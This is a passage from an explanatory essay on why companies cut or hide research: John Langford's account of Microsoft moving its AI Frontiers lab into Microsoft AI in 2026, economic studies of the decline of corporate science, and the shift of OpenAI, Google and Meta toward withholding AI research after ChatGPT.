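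Much of Microsoft Research's work was on agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps. It released AutoGen, software for coordinating agents, and Fara, an agent that operates a computer. Langford and others in New York did more basic research, developing a new training objective, an improved method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and a new model design called the Full-Bandwidth Transformer.

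The group also kept its code in a repository open by default to everyone in Microsoft Research. The repository included a tested system for training small models from scratch, which takes a lot of work to build. Langford knew of at least four attempts to build one, and the other three did not share their code that widely. That looks wasteful, particularly since a shortage of computing power often held AI Frontiers back.

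### Scaling against research

In early September 2026 Microsoft moved AI Frontiers into Microsoft AI. Langford could see a case for the move, since the two groups could concentrate their efforts and each was ahead of the other in some areas. But Microsoft AI was much larger, and its leaders had come from the start-up Inflection with what Langford considered an incompatible philosophy: "scaling, and aggressively not research".

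Scaling means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data with more computing power. Langford gives two reasons why an executive might prefer it. Plenty of evidence shows that bigger models make better predictions, and the returns to scale are far more predictable than the returns to research. If a manager spends $100 million on computing power, engineers can estimate in advance roughly how much better the next model will be. If the manager spends it on twenty research projects instead, one might produce a method worth far more, or all twenty might fail. A manager who has promised a better model by a certain date has good reason to buy the computing power.

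A division that works only on scaling still needs many skilled people, but mainly to find, create and clean data, which is quite different from what Langford's colleagues had been doing. Langford also writes that there was "plenty of evidence" that Microsoft AI did not really want them, though he doesn't describe the evidence.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, had stressed scale earlier in 2026, when Nadella gave him a job focused on building models. Thurrott's *Microsoft Reorgs Its AI Businesses* quotes an email to staff in which Suleyman wrote that his goal of superintelligence required building "frontier models, at scale". He added that, with the long-term plan for computing power settled, "we now have everything we need" to build models as good as any. The email fits Langford's description of the priorities, but it does not confirm that Suleyman was against research, since he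 also wrote about pushing the boundaries of what is possible.

Langford calls a scaling-only approach an understandable mistake, because people who find it hard to balance innovation and scale sometimes give up one completely. He argues that research pays too, citing the Full-Bandwidth Transformer. Experiments at the Chinese company ByteDance suggest that a variant of it might perform as well as a model twice its size. If so, a company could get the same capability for about half the training and running costs, in an industry whose investments are approaching a trillion dollars.

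This example shows that research can pay off enormously, but estimating its average return would require counting failed projects too. Langford chose a success, from work he co-wrote. His better point is that research complements scaling. A more efficient design gets more out of every dollar later spent on computing power, so the more a company plans to spend on scaling, the more the design is worth to it. That is a reason to spend something on research, though it doesn't settle how to divide the money.

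### Why Langford did not go back

Langford found places for his team as best he could and left Microsoft. He writes that every other founding leader of AI Frontiers "seems to have come to a similar conclusion". He talked to people at Microsoft Research about returning, but saw two obstacles.

One was that his work would have no way of being put to use. He had failed to get new methods adopted, or even seriously considered, inside Microsoft AI, and he expected to do no better from a separate laboratory. Microsoft Research could presumably still have let him do basic research, but without the close connection to products that had also drawn him to Yahoo and then Microsoft.

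The other obstacle was trust. Langford had understood the "basic deal" at Microsoft Research as good treatment for people who did good work. He believed AI Frontiers had done good work, and Microsoft had moved it without its consent. He would not be surprised if this happened again before the leaders of Microsoft Research learned to organise for the current situation. The Silicon Valley researchers could have made a similar complaint in 2014. In both cases Microsoft reorganised a laboratory that other scientists respected, and nobody at the company publicly faulted its work.

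Langford is a good witness to his own experience. He helped to set up AI Frontiers, so he knows why its founders wanted it, and he knows what happened when he proposed new methods at Microsoft AI. He also concedes the case for the merger and the value of scale, among other points, which makes his account more credible. But he is a weaker witness to what Suleyman and his colleagues intended. They had turned down his work, and they may have had reasons he did not know or accept, such as a shortage of computing power or doubts that his methods would work in much larger models. His experience covers about two months at most, and he can't speak for the researchers who stayed or for laboratories in other fields that the move did not affect.

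### Microsoft's account

Microsoft described the move differently. On 14 September, Microsoft Research announced that AI Frontiers was now part of Microsoft AI and would "pursue our same goal" of advanced research on agents and models. It called Microsoft AI "a natural fit".

The announcement appears above a statement that AI Frontiers champions openness by publishing its research and contributing to open-source software. The same words were already on the page in July, when the laboratory still belonged to Microsoft Research, so they are not a new promise. Microsoft may have kept them deliberately or just not updated them. Its description of Microsoft Research still called Lee president after he had given up the post, so old text on these pages is weak evidence of current policy.

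Langford's and Microsoft's accounts could both be true. EconoTimes, in *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026), noted that Langford might have meant that the group he helped organise was over, while Microsoft meant that the wider laboratory would continue. The laboratory's page still named Ece Kamar as its director. Some projects could easily survive while others stop. For example, Microsoft AI has an obvious use for agents that operate a computer, but a less obvious use for a new training objective if its leaders are content with the old one.

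Tsyganskiy's words about foundational research do not settle the disagreement either, because he wrote them six months before the move and Microsoft AI is not his division. Lee's interview is more helpful, because it shows that he knew, as head of research at the time, why a company might resist its own scientists' ideas. But he was talking about inventions that threaten an existing business. A design that halves the cost of a model would save Microsoft money, so if Microsoft AI turned it down, fear of disruption is probably not the reason. Langford's explanation, that Microsoft AI's leaders found scaling more predictable, fits better.

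The dispute could become clearer within a year. Microsoft's description will look fair if researchers from AI Frontiers publish new methods under Microsoft AI's name and Microsoft AI's models use some of them. If the researchers publish little, or only reports on finished models, Langford will look right about the research, although outsiders would still not know whether it had stopped or become secret.

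### The laboratories that remain

Microsoft Research has opened laboratories as well as lost them. On 24 July 2025, Microsoft announced a laboratory in Singapore, its first research laboratory in Southeast Asia, as part of Microsoft Research Asia (Microsoft, 2025). The laboratory's stated goals are to apply AI in industry, make basic advances in AI, and develop applications that are responsible and benefit society. It also trains local researchers and works with local institutions.

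A newer lab, Catalyst, is more closely connected to engineering. Microsoft Research says Catalyst's small teams learn from real users and that their work runs "from foundational theory to production code". Its topics include defending against automated attackers, checking where digital evidence comes from, and encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The emphasis on security fits Tsyganskiy's other job, though Microsoft has not said that he chose the topics. Catalyst is more directed than Levin's laboratory, but it does not do embedded research, since it is part of Microsoft Research.

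An earlier 2026 list from Microsoft Research included AI Frontiers, Health Futures and a laboratory in Nairobi. A more recent list omits all three and has nine entries: AI for Science, Catalyst, and laboratories in Beijing, Bengaluru, Montreal, New York, Redmond and the two Cambridges, in England and Massachusetts. AI Frontiers is missing because it moved, but it is unclear why Health Futures and Nairobi are missing. A missing name can mean a closure, as in 2014, when Microsoft removed the Silicon Valley laboratory from its list in the week it closed. But the recent list also omits Singapore, presumably because that laboratory belongs to Microsoft Research Asia, and Microsoft Research still had a page for Nairobi in mid-2026. The list alone doesn't show that Microsoft closed Health Futures or the Nairobi laboratory.

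These laboratories continue to publish. Microsoft Research says that its scientists and their collaborators have published tens of thousands of papers over thirty years, and that it shares "nearly all" of its research. It does not say how much it withholds, so outsiders cannot check the second claim. AI Frontiers was publishing until shortly before it moved. In July 2026 its page listed 266 items, including papers, software, videos and news. The recent papers included one on judging where an agent goes wrong while using the web, for that year's Conference on Language Modeling, and a June preprint on training agents to operate computers. Langford's New York colleagues released preprints on their training method and their new model design in August, weeks before the move.

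## Why do companies cut research that others can use?

When a company publishes research, it pays the whole cost but shares the benefits with anyone who reads the paper. Economists have argued since 1959 that companies therefore do less research than would be best for society. This can also explain why many companies cut back after 1980, if rivals had begun to benefit more from their research. Most of the evidence comes from Duke University economists Ashish Arora and Sharon Belenzon and their co-authors. It supports this explanation fairly well for large American companies in general, but only indirectly for software companies such as Yahoo and Microsoft.

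### Why companies do too little research, and why they do any

Richard Nelson argued in a 1959 article that basic research makes later inventions possible, often a great many, but nobody can predict which. A company that studies magnetism might help to improve hard disks, hospital scanners and electric motors. If it sells only hard disks, it has no reason to count the benefits to the other two when it decides how much to spend. Nelson wanted the results in the public domain, where every industry could try them. Much later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, he thought that many of the article's points had lasted, but one major point had not, because some results of basic research had turned out to be patentable and these patents were causing problems.

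Arrow (1962) made the argument more general in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, he gave three reasons to expect too little research in a free market: it is risky, the inventor can capture only part of its value, and its returns increase with use. Returns increase because a finding costs the same to produce whether one factory uses it or a thousand do, so a small user gains too little to pay for it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research. Better protection for inventors would not fully solve the problem, because a company that captured the whole value of a finding, for instance by charging for every use, would put off some people whose use would have cost nobody anything. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a report on computing research, considered several theoretical objections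 to public support but still concluded that too little would go into new knowledge without government money.

These arguments alone don't explain why companies publish research at all. In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal offered an explanation: doing research builds a company's absorptive capacity, its ability to use other people's research. A company may therefore have more reason to do research when universities and rivals publish more useful work.

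### The decision as a formula

A company deciding on a research project can compare three amounts:

Net gain = gain in its own products − profit lost to rivals who use the work − cost of the research

Suppose a project costs $10 million and is worth $14 million in the company's own products. If rivals use the published paper to improve their products and take sales that would have earned the company $3 million, the project still makes $1 million. If they take sales worth $6 million, it loses $2 million, even though the science and the company's own use of it are the same. A company can therefore have good reason to cut research that is going well.

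The project that loses $2 million could still benefit society. If rivals and customers together gain $9 million from the published work, society is $7 million better off overall, but the company receives none of the $9 million. Absorptive capacity can also make the project profitable. If the work teaches the company's scientists enough to adopt an outside method worth another $3 million, the company's gain rises to $17 million and the project makes $1 million, even with the larger loss to rivals.

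A company loses money when outsiders use its research only if those outsiders compete with it. If a hospital uses a chip maker's paper on imaging, the chip maker loses nothing. A company can try to reduce its losses to competitors by patenting the work or keeping it secret, which is a separate decision from whether to do the research.

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, studied this trade-off. In the model in their 2020 draft, a company first decides how much research to do. Its findings make innovation cheaper for the company and also for a rival. Both then choose how much to innovate, and finally they compete for customers. The company should keep adding research until

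saving in its own innovation costs = cost of the extra research + profit lost through the rival's extra innovation

where each term is for one more unit of research. When rivals learn more from the company's work, the last term grows and research becomes less attractive. But the model also allows for the opposite response. A rival's better product may force the company to innovate faster, and then its own research becomes more useful to it. Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether spillovers reduce research.

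### The fall in company science from 1980 to 2006

In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) studied more than 4,000 publicly traded American companies that had spent money on research and development and held at least one patent. The economists found 452,297 scientific papers from 1980 to 2006 with at least one author at these companies, and matched the companies to their patents, share prices and acquisitions.

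Part of the decline came from new companies that published little or nothing. To exclude this effect, the economists compared each company with itself over time. Companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s published about 25% fewer papers per decade, falling from roughly 19 a year to 14. The number of papers in the most influential quarter of journals fell by about a third, while the number in the least influential quarter hardly changed. Patenting rose over the same period.

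IBM shifted especially sharply from publishing to patenting. Its scientists published 594 papers in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and only 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 in 1992 to 3,626 in 2006. In 1989, IBM changed its rewards so that scientists had to earn between a quarter and half of their "points" through patents. It also required its research units to become more commercial. Both changes could have reduced the number of papers, so the drop alone doesn't show how much less research IBM did.

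The more original part of the work concerns what the research was worth. If companies cut research because it had become more expensive, their existing scientific expertise should have gained value, because it would cost more to replace, whereas it should have lost value if research had become less useful to them. For companies with established research programmes, the stock-market value associated with one more paper fell from about $900,000 in the 1980s to $295,000 a decade later, while the value of patents did not fall.

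Managers seem to have made the same judgement as investors. In the earlier years of a sample of 26,884 acquisitions, buyers paid more for companies with stronger publication records. That premium later fell to almost nothing, though buyers continued to pay for patents. Scientists at companies acquired from 1997 to 2004 also published less after the deal, which had not happened in earlier acquisitions.

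These values are correlations, and investors and managers could both have been wrong about research that would become valuable much later. But the acquisition prices make it harder to argue that companies were doing as much research as ever and hiding it, because a buyer that planned to keep results secret should still have paid for good scientists. The economists also point out that secretive companies would probably hold back applied papers first, whereas the decline was mostly in influential journals, which tend to publish more basic work. This is weaker evidence, because a company can patent an applied finding and then safely publish it. The data end in 2006, so they can't rule out secrecy in today's AI companies.

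National spending figures suggest that American companies shifted their spending toward development more than they abandoned research. Research fell from 28% of their research and development spending in 1985 to 21% in 2009, as most of the additional money went into development. Their total spending on research still grew slowly after inflation. In 2018 American businesses spent $337 billion on research and development, a fifth of it on research, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*.

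### When rivals use a company's papers

To test whether rivals' gains reduce research, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer used patents' citations of scientific papers to see who had used each company's work. They counted a patent's citation of its own company's paper as internal use. They counted a citation by another company's patent as a spillover, and gave it more weight if the two companies sold similar products. If a printer maker had published the paper, a citation by another printer maker would count for a lot, and one by a drug company for almost nothing.

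Their 2020 draft covers 3,807 listed American manufacturers from 1980 to 2015, with about 800,000 papers and 1.3 million patents. Companies published more when their own patents had used their earlier papers, and less when rivals' patents had. Investors also valued companies more highly when they used their own science, and less highly when rivals used it.

When a field such as superconductivity suddenly looks useful, a company will publish more about it and its rivals will cite the company more, which hides any harm that the rivals do. The economists corrected for this by using state tax credits for research, which lead rivals to patent more for reasons that have little to do with how promising the science is. With this correction, a 10% increase in rivals' citations was associated with about 1.5% fewer papers, twice the uncorrected estimate. Roughly two additional citations by the company's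 own patents offset three by rivals. The economists do not claim to have proved cause and effect, and the tax credits don't correct the estimate for internal use.

Over the period, the rate at which rivals' patents cited company science rose by about 350%, while the rate for companies' own patents rose by only 150%. The draft calculates that these two changes might account for up to 40% of the fall in corporate publication. This is probably too high, because the calculation multiplies the whole 350% by an estimate that applies to small changes. Compounding the same estimates gives a net fall in publication of about 13%. Papers relative to sales fell by about 60%, so rivals' use would account for closer to a fifth of the decline.

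Patent citations are an imperfect measure. Of the 2,781 companies that published, only 734 ever cited their own papers in a patent, although many of the others must have learned something from their research. But when the economists compared the citations with a 1994 survey of research managers, they found that companies whose patents cited more science also reported using more of it.

The laser printer was close enough to Xerox's main business to pay for the company's PARC laboratory, at least for a time, even though rivals profited from other inventions made there. Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher, contrasts photocopying with high-temperature superconductivity. Few others were interested in photocopying when Xerox brought it to market in 1950, so Xerox could patent a range of related techniques. But when two researchers at IBM's Zurich laboratory announced high-temperature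 superconductivity in the 1980s, groups at two universities and at Bell Labs made important further discoveries within weeks. Even if the field had become a big business, IBM would have had to share the profits with them.

It is less clear why rivals became quicker. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer speculate that information technology may have spread findings faster, or that discoveries may now have wider uses, so that a company's patents cover a smaller share of those uses.

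### When universities produce more science

If absorptive capacity is the main reason companies do research, they should do more of it as universities publish more. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, using data on listed American companies from 1980 to 2015. They looked separately at the papers, people with doctorates, and patents that universities produce, and estimated how much of each was relevant to each company's work.

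Here too, a promising technology could increase both university and company research. The economists therefore used changes in federal research budgets that depended on which politicians sat on the congressional subcommittees in charge of those budgets. Elections change who sits on these subcommittees for reasons mostly unrelated to technology.

An increase in university papers alone had little effect on companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in relevant doctorates, a large but not extraordinary change, raised companies' own papers by about 22% and their patents by 53%. The same increase in relevant university patents reduced companies' papers by about 33% and their patents by 51%. Company profits also fell, which suggests start-ups using university inventions did more to compete with established companies than to supply them.

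Companies' weak response to papers counts against a simple version of Cohen and Levinthal's argument, but not against all of it. In the peer-reviewed version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, the response is stronger in the life sciences and among companies near the technological frontier, which are probably best able to use new science. The 2018 work also found that citations to science in patents increased over time only among companies that published research. Leading computing laboratories may therefore still gain absorptive capacity from research, even if the average company does not.

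Companies may also have cut research because American universities caught up and companies had less reason to do the work themselves. In the working paper *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) used company data from the 1920s and 1930s and found that large companies near the frontier tended to invest in research where universities were behind. Bell Labs' early expertise in quantum theory fits this pattern.

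### Narrower companies and weaker monopolies

Nelson thought that a company with many lines of business had the best chance of using an unexpected result. If so, a company that sells off its side businesses should do less research. In a 2015 working paper, *Killing the Golden Goose?*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi compared companies whose range of business had narrowed most with those whose range had narrowed least. The greater narrowing was associated with a drop in papers equal to 87% of the average company's output.

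AT&T, for example, had fewer ways to use what Bell Labs discovered after it lost its local telephone companies and then its equipment business. But a new chief executive who sells off divisions may also cut the laboratory to save money, so having a narrower range of businesses may not be the cause. The published 2018 article lists narrowing only as a possibility. Narrowing also doesn't explain why Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley laboratory, because the company was expanding in games and cloud computing at the time.

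Monopoly matters because a monopolist has few rivals to lose sales to, so the second term in the formula is small. It also has profits to spend on projects that banks and investors would find hard to judge. Companies in concentrated industries were more likely to invest in research between the world wars, and the histories of AT&T, Xerox and IBM fit this pattern. In the 2015 working paper, companies facing more competition from Chinese imports published less and spent less on research and development, though they patented more. A large European study also found that Chinese competition increased patenting, but an American study found that it reduced it.

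Other researchers have found that American markets became more concentrated in recent decades, with a few very successful companies taking larger shares. If monopoly encourages research, these companies should have done more of it, not less. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer suggest, but did not test, that leading companies may now expect to lose their position sooner, which would make them act as though they had strong competitors even while their profits are high. This explanation would fit computing, where Microsoft dominated personal computers and then fell behind on mobile phones.

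Antitrust policy could either encourage or discourage corporate research. A government that stops a company from buying its competitors gives it a reason to invent products in its own laboratories. In the early twentieth century, antitrust policy was one of the pressures that led companies such as General Electric and DuPont to do this. But a government that breaks up a monopoly can also remove the money and the protection from rivals that made research profitable, as happened at AT&T in 1984. The Arora studies do not estimate either effect, so the evidence for both comes from histories of individual companies.

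### Pressure from shareholders

Many people blame impatient shareholders for cuts to research. Research costs money this quarter and may not pay off for ten years, so a manager who needs to meet a profit target can cut it without immediately hurting sales. Shareholders do trade more often than they used to. Annual trading on the New York Stock Exchange equaled 12% of the total value of its shares in 1960 and 73% in 1987. By 2010 the figure for American exchanges was about 300%, which implies that the average investor held a share for four months.

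The best evidence against this explanation is in a footnote to the 2018 article. The footnote covers European companies, both listed and private, between 1997 and 2007, about 3,600 of which published papers. If stock-market pressure were the main cause, listed companies should have cut their research faster, because private companies have no daily share price to protect. But private companies reduced their publishing at about the same rate.

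This makes the stock market unlikely to be the main cause of the general decline. However, private owners can also be impatient, and the economists had no figures for what these companies spent on research. Shareholders may still matter a great deal in particular cases. Yahoo's falling revenue and possible sale plausibly explain why it dissolved its laboratory in 2016, even if its competitors gained nothing from its papers.

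Financial trouble can make a company cut research that would have been profitable. A Yahoo project like the one in the example, with an expected profit of $1 million, would in principle have been worth doing even in a bad year. But Yahoo would have had to spend $10 million first, and investors already worried about the company might not have believed its forecast. A company with plenty of money may also cut research if losses to rivals make it unprofitable.

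### Buying start-ups instead

A company can also let others do the research and buy the result. Suppose the $10 million project would make a $1 million profit, but a start-up is developing the same method. If the start-up succeeds, the company can buy it for $12 million and get the $14 million benefit, making $2 million instead of $1 million. The company also avoids paying for failures, because it can wait to see which start-up succeeds. However, a competitor may buy the start-up first, or the start-up may decide not to sell.

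Getting inventions from outside became easier after 1980. A law that year encouraged universities to patent and license their inventions, venture capital grew, and stronger patents made inventions safer to trade. A survey of more than 6,000 American companies, which Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi cite, found that 49% of the innovating firms got their most important new product of 2007 to 2009 from outside. But universities, start-ups and other technology specialists supplied only 17% of all the inventions, although these were the most valuable.

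The 2015 working paper found a decline even after adding the papers of acquired companies to the buyers' own, which suggests that companies were not simply buying research instead of doing it. Buyers wanted patents and products, and the premium they had paid for a publication record disappeared. A start-up with good scientists but nothing to sell therefore had to survive longer before anyone would buy it.

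Start-ups are a more realistic alternative to in-house laboratories in computing than in most industries. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) found in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* that start-ups backed by venture capital had mostly entered the life sciences and information technology, while both large companies and start-ups neglected chemicals and materials. Microsoft's AI division and Yahoo's new research group both have leaders who came from start-ups. These cases show that a company can gain new AI skills quickly without building a laboratory first, though neither proves that a company closed a laboratory because it could buy one elsewhere.

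### How well the evidence fits computing

Nearly all of these estimates are averages across many industries. The 2018 article has separate results for electronics and telecommunications, and the 2015 working paper has them for information technology and semiconductors, where papers relative to research spending fell faster than in chemicals. The 2021 work on rivals' citations is less helpful here because it covers only manufacturers, which presumably excludes Microsoft and Yahoo, and because patents are a poor record of how software companies use ideas.

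The 2018 article found no sign in patents that computing needed less science. Patents cited more science than before, and the science they cited was no older. Some people have argued otherwise. The Economist claimed in 2007 that many of the field's big scientific questions had been answered well enough, and that innovation now came from rearranging existing technology, as with Dell's supply chain and Apple's iPod. Progress in AI since 2018 has made that claim look plainly wrong.

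AI is also the main exception to the general retreat. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues wrote in 2023 that IBM, Microsoft and Google were still investing in AI and quantum computing research. A 2019 essay in Caixin questioned whether large companies' hiring of machine-learning experts meant a return to the old kind of laboratory. It argued that the experts were getting quick results on problems such as advertising auctions but had created entirely new markets in only a few cases, and that established companies still depended on outside inventions to grow.

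ChatGPT, released three years later, partly supports the essay. It created a new market, and it came from OpenAI rather than an established company. But it relied on the transformer, a model design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Google used the design widely in its own products, so the first term in the formula was large. The second term was also large, though nobody at Google could have reliably estimated it when the paper came out.

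## Why did AI companies publish freely, and why do they now hold work back?

In the 2010s, Google, Facebook and other large companies published much of their AI research. The scientists they wanted to hire expected to publish, and publishing also helped the companies set technical standards and benefit from outsiders' improvements. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the leading companies began to withhold more of their methods. They cite competition and safety, often both for the same decision.

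### What publishing is worth to a scientist

A company that lets its scientists publish may be able to pay them less. The economist Scott Stern tested this in a 2004 study, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, which Williams (2015) explained to MIT students in *Scientific workforce*.

Companies that allow publishing tend to attract more capable people, who earn more anywhere, so comparing salaries across companies is misleading. In Stern's raw figures, the employers friendliest to science seemed to pay more. Stern therefore compared the offers each person received, using 164 offers to 66 biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job and had more than one offer. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the recruit could continue existing research. Among offers to the same biologist,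 the ones friendlier to science came with lower salaries, even when Stern left out university jobs.

Publishing can push pay in either direction. If it makes scientists more productive, the company may share the gain with them, and if scientists value it for its own sake, they will accept less money. In simplified form, Stern's model is:

Difference in pay = scientist's share of the extra productivity − value the scientist puts on doing open science

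Suppose publishing makes a biologist worth $8,000 a year more to a company, which passes on half of that in salary. If the biologist would give up $10,000 a year to be able to publish, the company can offer $6,000 a year less than a competitor that doesn't allow publishing. Stern's result implies that the pay scientists would give up to publish is usually larger than the raise they get because publishing makes them more valuable.

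The sample was small, and jobs differ in ways that a survey can miss. *The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that the extra pay they wanted for giving up publishing varied widely, and some wanted none. Those who valued publications mainly for their careers asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More capable and better-trained scientists asked for more, so a company that bans publishing has to raise pay most for the scientists it probably most wants to hire.

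Neither study covers AI researchers, but some of the field's leaders thought the same way. When Facebook recruited Yann LeCun in 2013 to found its AI laboratory, FAIR, he made open publication a condition of taking the job. OpenAI, founded in December 2015, promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Within a month, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to colleagues that sharing everything was right in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". He thought it would later be "totally OK to not share the science". OpenAI released the email in 2024 during a dispute with Elon Musk.

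A model by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, which Williams also covers, suggests why such a policy might be temporary. Scientists demand higher pay to work on problems somebody else chooses. Take a line of research with ten stages, all of which must succeed to produce a drug worth $10 billion. If each stage has an even chance of success, the project is worth about $10 million before the first stage and $5 billion before the last, ignoring costs. Early on, it makes sense to pay scientists less and let them follow their interests. Near the end, so much money depends on the next step that it is worth paying them more to do exactly what the project needs. The model also implies this change should come earlier when the final product is worth more.

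The same reasoning applies to publishing, although the economists were comparing universities with companies and modeled who chooses the problems, not who can read the results. In 2013 few people could say when AI research would earn much money, so companies gave up little expected income by offering researchers the freedom to publish as part of their compensation. After ChatGPT, companies expected to earn much more, and sooner.

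### Standards and other people's improvements

Google learned early that when a company publishes an idea without the code, others may build the standard version. In a 2004 paper, it described MapReduce, its method for very large computations, but it did not release the code. Outside programmers used the paper to write their own version, Hadoop, which became the industry's usual tool, with Yahoo as its main backer. By the time Google wanted to sell cloud computing, many potential customers had written their software for Hadoop, and in 2015 Google launched a service to run it.

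That same year, Google released its machine-learning software, TensorFlow, along with its source code. Students and other companies could learn to use Google's tools, report faults and add features. Some of the students would later apply for jobs at Google already knowing the tools.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar argument in a 2024 open letter about releasing the weights of its AI models. Meta had published its server and data centre designs and suppliers had standardised on them, which he said had saved the company billions of dollars. He also pointed out that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. Because Meta earns its money from advertising, it loses less when others copy its models than a company that charges customers to use them.

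Companies also learned from one another's papers. In 2020 OpenAI published measurements of how language models improve as they grow. DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, checked the findings and in 2022 published a correction, which said that for the same computing budget, developers should train smaller models on more data. OpenAI could then use the correction. If it had kept its measurements secret, it might have spent longer training models that were too large.

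### The Transformer

In June 2017 eight researchers released *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper from Google that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Earlier models typically read a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. A Transformer compares all the words at once, which lets many processors share the training. The paper gave the equations, layer sizes and training settings, and reported that the larger model took three and a half days to train on eight processors. Google also released code, so other researchers could rebuild and test the system.

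OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer design in 2018; the T stands for "transformer". Four years later a descendant of that model powered ChatGPT, which threatened Google's search business. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. At the time, Google DeepMind (2023) listed Transformers among the advances that "laid much of the foundations of the current AI industry". Google was boasting about its research, but that research had also helped nearly all of its competitors.

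Google's losses had causes other than the paper. Google had a chatbot well before ChatGPT but was cautious about releasing it. In Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a spokesman said that a research prototype is a long way from a reliable product that people can safely use every day. All eight researchers who wrote the paper had also left by 2023, taking their knowledge with them. One went to OpenAI, and most of the others founded start-ups. The paper's central idea, attention, had come from a university group in Montreal three years before, so another laboratory might well have found something like the Transformer by itself. Secrecy would probably have given Google a head start of uncertain length.

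Google's patent on the design gave it little protection either, and the company has not publicly sued any competitor over it. Patents protect AI methods poorly because a rival trains its models inside its own data centres, where the patent's owner can't see which methods it uses. Microsoft's old practice of patenting an invention and then publishing it works better for products that a competitor can buy and take apart.

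### Keeping the research and hiding it

In the earlier example, a company cancelled a $10 million project that would have been worth $14 million in its own products, because rivals would have used the published work to take $6 million from it. It could instead have done the research and kept the results secret.

Suppose secrecy prevents the full $6 million loss but adds $2 million to recruitment costs, because some scientists refuse to come and others want more pay. The company then makes $2 million (14 − 10 − 2), so it continues the research but keeps it secret. Publishing the same work would bring rivals and customers $9 million, as before; assume they gain nothing if it stays secret.

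| Decision | Company | Rivals and customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | −$2 million | +$9 million | +$7 million |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep secret | +$2 million | 0 | +$2 million |

Without secrecy, the company in this example would have cancelled the project rather than publish the work. Secrecy was therefore better for society than cancellation, though publication would have been better still. People who condemn the company for secrecy are assuming that it would otherwise have published.

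The company might also hide research that it could profitably publish. If rivals would take only $3 million, the company would make $1 million by publishing the work and $2 million by keeping it secret. It will publish only if it would lose less to rivals than it would lose through secrecy.

The company also has to be able to keep the method secret. If there is an even chance that rivals will learn it anyway, perhaps by hiring the scientists, the company's expected loss to rivals is $3 million and the project loses $1 million overall, so the company would cancel it after all.

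The $2 million recruitment cost depends on what other employers do. When most leading laboratories published, a scientist who disliked secrecy could easily move to another. Once several restrict publication, the scientist has fewer places to go with comparable computing power, and each company can keep work secret at a lower recruitment cost. This may partly explain why the change spread so quickly after 2022.

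### OpenAI, Google and Meta become more closed

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and mix of training text. In March 2023 the company released the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which described the model's exam results and safety testing at length but left out its size, design, hardware, computing power, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It said it planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

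In an interview with The Verge that week, Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that competition was the more important of the two reasons at the time, but that safety would become more important later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past. His ranking is unusually good evidence, because a company that wanted to look responsible had an incentive to put safety first.

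According to a Washington Post story summarised by Slashdot (2023), Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told researchers in February 2023 not to share their work outside the company until Google had turned it into products. The merger that created Google DeepMind followed in April. Former employees told Sifted that some researchers would rather leave and start something of their own than wait to see how the turn towards products affected them.

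In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Researchers now needed several approvals before publishing, and some papers had to wait six months, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* says the delay applied to work the company considered strategic, and quotes a current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Others complained about the effect on their careers, and one called a ban on publishing a "career killer", according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

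Google DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research and was balancing this with its strategic interests. The Financial Times relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some of them may have had grievances, but ITdaily reports that the company conceded their main point, that its policy had changed. Nobody has published a count of blocked papers, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules affect a few papers about the company's Gemini models or a large part of its work.

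Meta, which had been the most open of the large American AI companies, cut some open research in 2025 while continuing to spend heavily on AI. In October it cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation, including some at FAIR and some in product and infrastructure teams, but spared a new group building its most advanced models. Alexandr Wang, who ran the organisation, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision. The Information reported that month that FAIR's papers now needed an extra review, and that this had upset LeCun.

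LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a start-up that would develop world models, AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He had argued for years that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta was putting most of its money into them. The reported review may have made leaving easier, but this disagreement over what to research would have given him a reason to go even if FAIR could still publish everything.

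By July 2025, Zuckerberg had become more cautious about openness too. He wrote that month that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as open source. Meta also had a commercial reason to be careful, because it was competing much harder to build the best model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

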